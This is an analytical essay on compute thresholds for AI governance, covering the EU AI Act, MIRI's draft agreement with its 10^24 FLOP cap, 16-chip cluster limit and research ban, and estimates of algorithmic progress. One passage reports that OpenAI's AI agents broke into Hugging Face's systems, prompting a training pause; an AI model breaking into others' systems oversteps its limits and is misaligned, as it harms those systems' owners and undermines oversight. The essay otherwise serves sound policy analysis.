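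The AI Act's reference to the state of the art strongly favours raising its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An efficiency gain available to every developer also improves the leading models, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gets better without getting closer to the frontier. Algorithmic progress would justify a lower threshold only if some developers caught up with the leaders while using far less compute. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports this reading, describing the purpose of an update as continuing to single out the most advanced models. It also mentions the possibility of adding further thresholds.

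California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes to keep it applying to models at the frontier. The legislature would have to act for any change to take effect. The first recommendations are due around the start of 2027. This requirement also tends to push the compute threshold up, since frontier models are trained with increasing amounts of compute.

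Biden's order was more neutral. It directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them as needed, and it set 10^26 as the interim figure. New York's figure is in the statute, which the legislature can amend.

### The advice to raise the European line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think that compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve. The current threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing.

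They list reasons for moving the line both ways. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Limited staff is a reason to raise it, and so is society's adaptation, because a capability that was once dangerous may become less so when defences improve. They then consider three methods:

- The threshold could follow the largest known training run, for example at one-tenth of its size. This adjusts automatically, but companies could influence the line by choosing what to disclose.
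- Regulators could review it on a fixed schedule, with outside consultation. Developers could plan around the dates, and could also time their runs to suit them.
- A permanent expert body could assess it continuously. That allows a quick response to a breakthrough and leaves developers less certain about what rules they will face.

The first method is weak because it depends on the size of the largest training run, which may be undisclosed. Based on the largest run with a published estimate, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest undisclosed run has kept to the historical trend, at nearly 4 × 10^27, the threshold should be almost 4 × 10^26, or about eight times higher. Only the companies have the information needed to tell which figure is right.

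Erben and colleagues lean towards the permanent body, with reviews twice a year. The largest training runs grow four- or fivefold annually, so a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for them to roughly double. Their own threshold may not last long, because Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, more than the 10 to 20 they want regulators to examine.

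Lowering the threshold should be a "last resort", in their view, because it would cover many old models. If efficiency ever improved faster than compute grew, regulators might have to lower it anyway and exempt models based on when they were developed.

The study recommends counting more kinds of compute than Heim, one of its four authors, did in 2024. Its rule counts any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Training practice had changed in the meantime, most visibly when DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training. Erben and colleagues write that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

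Some of their allowances are sensible ways to save paperwork but would work badly under a cap, because a developer facing a ban would use every allowance in full. They would take the geometric mean of two estimates of each run, one from the hardware used and one from the model's size and data. If the estimates were 1.2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^25, the mean would be 9.8 × 10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26. They would also let developers leave out smaller operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

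### No change by late 2026

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission was to brief member states on its plans that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision. In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

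The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay other obligations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10^25. A scientific panel that advises on the Act met in November to plan its first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the meeting's topics. By then, part of the debate had shifted to enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare, including their compute use.

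The EU has discussed its compute threshold for well over a year without changing it, even though the Commission can start the process alone. That may reflect a preference for predictable rules more than neglect. Still, this record is discouraging for a treaty that would need many governments to agree on a new limit every year.

### Why a reporting line rises and a cap falls

A threshold aimed at the leading models has to rise with their compute, while a cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that frontier compute grows fivefold a year and that training efficiency doubles each year, a round number chosen for illustration. After two years, a reporting threshold that began at 10^26 would be at 2.5 × 10^27, and a cap that began at 10^24 would be at 2.5 × 10^23. The gap between them would have grown from a factor of 100 to 10,000.

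Political pressure pushes both numbers up. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help local firms, and governments would get the same request about a cap. None of the laws above has a procedure that lowers the number by default.

### The 2026 pledges to slow training

In the second half of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies began to call publicly for slower progress. In late July, more than 1,000 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter sought the means to slow down but did not propose a compute figure.

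*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. If so, slowing frontier development would also slow some of the efficiency gains that weaken a fixed cap.

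OpenAI went further than a letter and paused some training for two weeks in August, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The hold covered only that run, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it. Because the run was post-training, a limit that counted only pre-training would not have applied to it.

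In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, writes that he asked for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, and notes that Europe had already written much of this into law in August 2025.

Amodei added detail in a second essay on 30 November, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as still calling a pause or stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

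A delay of this kind only postpones training, and once it ends the developer may train a model as large as it can afford. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks and about 50% in 90 days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is weaker still. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), lists commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and these commitments cover how a company supervises itself without capping what it trains.

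Anthropic followed in October with a draft federal bill whose thresholds are based on harm. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that a federal judge could suspend a model only over an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. No other official could suspend a model's development. A federal agency could hardly enforce a compute cap under that rule, let alone lower one each year. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

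The most restrictive proposal in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a similar effort in Britain. Public descriptions of these bills define the ban by what a system could do and mention no FLOP limit.

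## MIRI's draft agreement: a 10^24 FLOP cap with a ban on algorithm research

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues with the same 10^24 FLOP cap as Miotti's treaty. The two differ most in how they deal with better training methods. Miotti's treaty relies on a yearly review of the threshold, while MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that produces the improvements.

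MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. Neither country could do much alone. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause that nobody enforced in other countries would probably gain a couple of years. MIRI concedes that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

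### The four limits

The draft sets three limits on training compute and one on hardware:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may post-train a model with more than 10^23 FLOP in one run. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP must report it in advance and get approval, and inspectors may monitor it.
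- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips must sit in a declared facility that is open to inspection.

Developers could train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. OpenAI would have needed approval for GPT-3, which used about 30 times that amount, but not for GPT-2, which used about a quarter of it.

To get a training run approved, the developer would have to hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give officials supervised access to the data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. During the run, a new international office called the Coalition Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. It could also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving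 cars.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP partly because 16 H100s need about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist wouldn't exceed it by accident. Models trained at that scale have also appeared harmless so far. The technical body could test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and to notice any progress that the research ban had failed to stop.

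### Why the cap is below existing models

The main reason MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives for conservative limits is uncertainty about where danger begins. As with Miotti's number, the argument supports a low cap but not 10^24 in particular.

The choice of reference model has a larger effect on the cap. Scher and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025 and which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They set the cap at a third of that. Grok 4 took more than 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so a cap based on the largest known run would have been far looser. DeepSeek-V3 seems the better guide, because a cap should be based on the smallest amount of compute that has produced a near-frontier model.

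The gap between 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP is meant as a buffer against better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate the buffer lasts about a year, and by late 2026 a training run at the cap would roughly match DeepSeek-V3. No government has adopted the agreement. MIRI lists algorithmic progress before the agreement takes effect among the considerations, and the draft allows negotiators to change the thresholds. If they finished in late 2028, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one of about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with 2025 algorithms.

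Waiting for clearer evidence of danger could also make enforcement harder. Once developers have trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, a government has to control how people run it as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find controlling its use much harder than detecting training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't obviously have such abilities, but that judgement already needs another look, because in 2026 Amodei was proposing a wait before a powerful new model could help to develop its successor.

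### The arms-control precedents

Several treaties have set numerical limits, which leave less room for dispute than a ban on "dangerous" weapons would. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues also cite two agreements that set limits below what countries already had:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships. The treaty listed them by name.
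- START, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

These precedents show that rival powers have accepted limits lower than their existing arsenals, but the comparison with AI is loose. START required both countries to give up some weapons and let them keep thousands, whereas MIRI's draft would let everybody keep their existing AI models but stop anyone from training another as large. This is easier for companies in that they lose no existing product, but harder in that they lose the next one. Unlike a warhead limit, a compute cap may also need revising when someone finds a better algorithm.

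Past agreements of this kind have a mixed record of lasting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban most intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues respond with strict exit terms. A country must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Miotti's treaty required six months' notice and had no such condition. If a country left and then tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow the others to use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber operations or military strikes.

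### Models already above the line

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's treaty would have made it illegal to own them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, because no government could recall every copy already public.

They would restrict further training instead. Without the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, a company could take an old model that was ten times over the cap and add almost another 10^24 FLOP of training. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute, or roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, on post-training, so turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would have taken about eight times the limit.

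Scher and colleagues explain the 10^23 limit as a rule for old models, but the article's wording covers every post-training run. A company that lawfully pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore use no more than 10^23 FLOP on any later post-training run. They may have intended this, but if not, lawyers would have to fix the wording.

The limits apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer could plan nine post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, totaling about 8 × 10^23. Every run of that size needs approval, so inspectors could refuse the later ones, but they would not see a series of runs below 10^22 FLOP.

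### Where the 16-chip limit comes from

People could evade the FLOP limits by training on hardware that nobody inspects. The draft therefore limits the speed of uninspected clusters so that reaching 10^24 FLOP on one would take impractically long.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of full speed, which they call optimistic but realistic. That comes to about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 1.58 × 10^16 for sixteen. Dividing 10^22 by this gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. For 10^24 it takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. The same arithmetic for other clusters, with the date by which they expect authorities to have found each size, looks like this:

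| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Authorities find all such clusters by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise, because a smaller number would be safer but small clusters are hard to find. A data center with 100,000 chips needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines. Sixteen H100s draw about as much as 16 American homes. Scher and colleagues expect difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips and admit that 16 will be challenging, though they would consider a threshold of 8.

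They also want to leave ordinary people alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. But MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Universities with larger clusters would have to open their sites to inspectors or move their chips to an inspected site, and they could keep using the moved chips remotely.

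To prevent people from avoiding the rule by splitting a large cluster into groups of 16, the draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on one job. It would therefore allow two standard servers with eight H100s each in one building, but not three.

Two weaknesses remain. The agreement gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, but according to its appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to continue for two years. Someone who hid just under 100 chips for that long could complete about six runs of 10^24 FLOP. The chip limit also gives weaker protection against illegal post-training. Sixteen chips can reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a patient group could exceed it without owning a cluster subject to inspection.

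One reader thought a limit of 16 chips was too strict and suggested 64. He calculated that 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat the largest known training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. He argued that 64 chips would still need about 50 years, even if algorithms became ten times better. A member of MIRI's team replied that 8-bit arithmetic makes the chips twice as fast as the reader had assumed, that algorithms have already improved by more than ten times, and that most of the disagreement came from comparing with 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24. MIRI has the stronger argument. At the speed above, 64 chips would perform DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about 18 months, although they might not have enough memory for a model that large.

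### Would a limit on compute be enough?

Scher and colleagues justify the research ban by arguing that a limit on compute alone would fail because better methods would continue to advance AI. They worry about gradual and sudden gains, and about kinds of AI that need little compute.

Gradual algorithmic gains would weaken the chip limit as well as the cap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls at the same rate. The limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would reach the level of a home computer in three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong even if they could.

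The calculation probably overstates the speed. A home computer has far less memory than a rack of H100s. More importantly, the threefold estimate comes from years when companies could test their ideas in ever larger runs, which a compute cap would prevent. A cap would therefore slow algorithmic research even without a ban, though it's hard to guess by how much.

Still, compute limits on their own would probably stop working eventually, and even an imperfect research ban could be worth having because it could delay that a great deal. If, for illustration, the ban cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3 times to 1.3 times, the limit would take 15 to 19 years to reach the level of a home computer.

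Sudden gains are harder to plan for. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. A discovery of that size would let 16 uninspected chips match a 10^24 FLOP run using today's algorithms in a little over 100 days instead of two years. A cap lowered on a fixed schedule would fall too slowly to offset the gain. A research ban makes such a discovery less likely, but gives anyone who makes one a strong reason to hide it.

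The research ban looks weakest against approaches outside today's deep learning. Scher and colleagues expect these to need far less compute, in which case neither the cap nor the chip inspections would catch them, and the ban would be the only defence. Yet they acknowledge that such a project might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware. An intelligence agency would struggle to find a project like that. Their argument shows that a compute cap needs other measures alongside it, but not that a research ban would work in this case.

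### What the research ban covers

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

1. Training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise its abilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed to develop such systems.
2. Methods for training across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits.
3. Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

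Research on distributed training would weaken the 16-chip limit by letting many small clusters do the work of a large one. More efficient chips use less power, which makes a secret data center easier to hide.

Officials at the technical body would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

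The technical body would also keep a whitelist of approved techniques, and developers could use nothing else in a run of more than 10^22 FLOP. This makes inspection easier, because an inspector who finds an unlisted method in the training code doesn't have to decide whether it is dangerous. The method is also evidence that somebody has done forbidden research. However, the whitelist doesn't apply to smaller runs, so a researcher could still test a new method in them on uninspected chips. The agreement doesn't restrict prompting either, since prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, but the technical body would watch for new prompting techniques that made old models more capable.

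To detect banned research, the United States and China would interview researchers, monitor the employment of people who used to work in restricted fields, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors looking for a large project could focus on this group, which seems small enough to follow. But a new idea could come from someone outside it, since about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

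Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs to give them less reason to sell their knowledge.

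The nuclear case is the closest in severity but probably the least comparable in practice. Governments started nuclear weapons programmes and controlled much of the knowledge from the beginning, whereas AI know-how is already spread across private companies and published papers, as Scher and colleagues recognise. The US Supreme Court has also never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb's design, but dropped the case before the Court could rule. An American ban on publishing better training algorithms would very likely raise the same question.

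### Thirty days and two vetoes

A research ban won't stop every improvement, so the limits have to be adjustable. The technical body would test models trained in the monitored band and could propose lower thresholds if they were more capable than expected. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, supervises the technical body, and each Council member can veto its decisions.

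If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

If tests showed that a new method halved the compute needed for a given ability, the Director-General could immediately cut the cap to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. But if China or the United States objected, the cap would return to 10^24 a month later, even though the method would still exist. The consensus rule does protect against pressure to relax the limits, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also lets either country effectively loosen the cap by blocking a reduction.

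The approval rule for individual runs partly makes up for this. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written consent from both countries' inspectors. If China thinks the cap should be 5 × 10^23 and the United States disagrees, Chinese inspectors can refuse to approve any larger run, including one in Texas. In practice the stricter country would set the cap for both. Under Miotti's treaty, a deadlock would leave developers free to train up to the existing limit.

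This is a clever feature, if Scher and colleagues intended it, but it could also wreck the agreement. A country loses nothing directly by refusing runs, and the other side can retaliate by refusing harmless ones. A quarrel over tariffs could easily hold up an American hospital's diagnostic model. To avoid this, each side would have to show restraint for decades, which seems a lot to ask.

### Objections to the research ban

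Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". When they posted the proposal online, some readers who shared their fears about superintelligence still objected to the research restrictions.

One critic argued that the ban would badly slow research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. He said such research needs not only time but also money, talent, compute and capable AI systems, both to assist researchers and to experiment on. He would prefer to work out which research governments can safely permit, and then study models that are as capable as possible at minimal risk. He also thought the paper blurred the difference between "we need to halt for decades" and "we might need to", and he agreed only with the second.

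Another participant defended the draft, arguing that safety researchers who needed more compute could apply to the international body for it. The text partly supports this, since the technical body can authorise exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations. But either government could veto them, and it isn't clear that an exception to the training limits would also lift the research ban. The underlying disagreement is about how useful AI systems above today's level would be for alignment research before they became too dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment quickly, or that anyone could be confident of controlling them. If they are wrong, the ban would slow the alignment research that is meant to make lifting it possible.

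A second critic welcomed the attempt to ban such research but pointed out how little of it the draft defines. As he summarized it, a committee decides what counts as research towards human-level AI and then bans it. He feared that under political pressure the committee could draw a useless boundary and pretend it was good. He suggested some concrete tests, such as banning any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. A member of the MIRI team replied that they didn't have good answers yet about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on them. The missing details are a serious gap because the case for keeping the cap at 10^24 depends on the ban.

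Critics also doubted that the agreement would last. One who had run several war games of similar arrangements reported that the arrangements often broke down. Another asked why any superpower would give up so much power. The MIRI team replied that they were assuming leaders already very worried about superintelligence, and that countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips or risk having their projects disrupted. This explains fairly well why a smaller country might join, but less well why the United States or China would start the agreement.

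### The treaty published with the book

MIRI's researchers had written an earlier version to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the same compute limits and describes many of its numbers as guesses. Its 16-chip limit is twice the one that the book calls clearly safe. The two versions differ mainly in who makes decisions and in how much research they restrict:

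| | Treaty published with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries, usually deciding by majority | United States and China, each with a veto |
| Runs above 10^22 FLOP | Approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority vote | Both countries must approve |
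| Exceptions to the cap | Two-thirds vote | Technical body decides, subject to veto |
| Restricted algorithm research | Any improvement in frontier training methods that raises capability or efficiency, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Significant gains in capability or dramatic savings in compute; other paradigms if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence |
| Whitelist of techniques | None | Required above 10^22 FLOP |

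A majority vote would make it easier to keep a lower cap in place, because no single country could block it. But other countries could then outvote the United States and China on their own AI industries, which would give both a reason to stay out. A member of the MIRI team said that the later version moves away from a powerful central agency and relies on the main countries and their existing intelligence services for most of the verification. He described the change of name from "treaty" to "agreement" as mostly rhetorical.

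The narrower research ban is easier to defend, but it may miss the gradual progress that worries Scher and colleagues most. A threefold gain in a year can come from many small improvements, none of them "dramatic" by itself. The whitelist helps because a developer couldn't use even a small unlisted improvement in a large run. Its effect depends largely on whether officials resist adding modest improvements to the list each year.

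MIRI's 2026 summary keeps every limit from the November draft and describes how the United States and China might reach such an agreement. They would first track chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information and notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits. By that point, algorithm research would have continued without restriction for years, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit much more capable models than the drafters had in mind.

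## How fast a cap would have to fall to hold capability constant

MIRI's draft assumes that training becomes about three times more efficient every year, and it relies on a research ban to slow that down. Without an effective ban, a cap can hold capability constant only by falling as fast as training efficiency improves. That rate is poorly known, but the more credible estimates for leading models range from about 3 to 10 times a year. After three years, a 10^27 FLOP cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^25 if efficiency improved 3 times a year, or to 10^24 if it improved 10 times a year.

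### The rule for a falling cap

Researchers describe these gains in terms of effective compute, which is the FLOP a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. After a sixfold gain, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, because methods from the reference date would have needed about that much to match it.

Call the starting cap C₀, the cap after t years Cₜ, and the factor by which efficiency grows each year g. After t years efficiency has grown by g^t, so a run that uses the whole cap has an effective compute of g^t × Cₜ. Holding that at its starting level means g^t × Cₜ = C₀, and therefore:

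Cₜ = C₀ / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^27 operations would have to fall to about 1.9 × 10^26 after 18 months to hold capability constant. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the cap would have to halve every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, which is 7.6 months for a threefold gain, 4.6 months for a sixfold gain and two months for a sixtyfold gain.

In practice, regulators would lower a cap in steps. If they cut it once a year, a developer who trains just before the cut gets g times the intended effective compute, where g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If g is six, quarterly cuts would reduce this to about 1.6 times. Regulators could also set each year's cap at the level needed at the end of the year, but the cap would then be too strict for most of the year.

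Mistakes about g compound too. If regulators assume a threefold annual gain and the true figure is tenfold, then after three years the cap will allow 37 times as much effective compute as intended. If they make the opposite mistake, it will allow only 1/37 of the intended amount.

The rule also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. There is good reason to doubt this, especially as the cap falls further from the scale at which researchers measured g.

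### What researchers have measured

In an early measurement from 2020, OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, which meant efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such estimates depend on the performance target. Better methods seem to matter little if early models could have reached the target with a bit more compute, and seem to explain almost everything if early models might never have reached it.

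The threefold figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results, from 2012 to 2023, on how well models predict Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. They started with a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. To separate gains due to better methods from gains due to size, they added terms that let each parameter and each word of data count for more over time. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of about 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the yearly gain to 1.5 to 64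 times.

This estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with benchmarks instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the small and large models within each generation in the same way. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points of capability. Among the leading models, better methods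 added 0.297 points a year at constant compute. A year of better methods was therefore worth 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 such multiplications, equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute (e^1.77).

The sixfold figure depends heavily on those Llama models, of which there were only twelve. The first two generations give annual gains of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, which Ho and colleagues couldn't explain. The full range is 1 to 50 times. They found a ninefold annual gain, with estimates from 3 to 40 times, when they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

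Aaron Scher, the first-named author of MIRI's draft agreement, instead measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least compute used to reach it. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most.

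He checked the result against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly 40-fold a year. His best guess, which also took other studies into account, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed that algorithmic progress across all of training is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two lower figures, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year and an estimate of 3 times a year based on falling prices for open models.

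| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods, same benchmarks | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
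| Scher, 2025, weighted average | Same data | 60 times | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on the published estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

These figures are not fully independent, because Ho is the first author of both studies and wrote Epoch AI's review, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. The threefold estimate leaves out post-training, where developers have made large gains since 2023. The later studies capture some of those gains because their benchmarks test finished models, but they mostly count only pre-training compute. Reasoning models also widen the gap, since part of their ability comes from longer inference.

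Catching up is also easier than leading. A developer that follows can train on the outputs of a stronger model, and it already knows that the goal is achievable. The leader may also have used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one level of the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. In an even more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would cut the compute needed by an implausible factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

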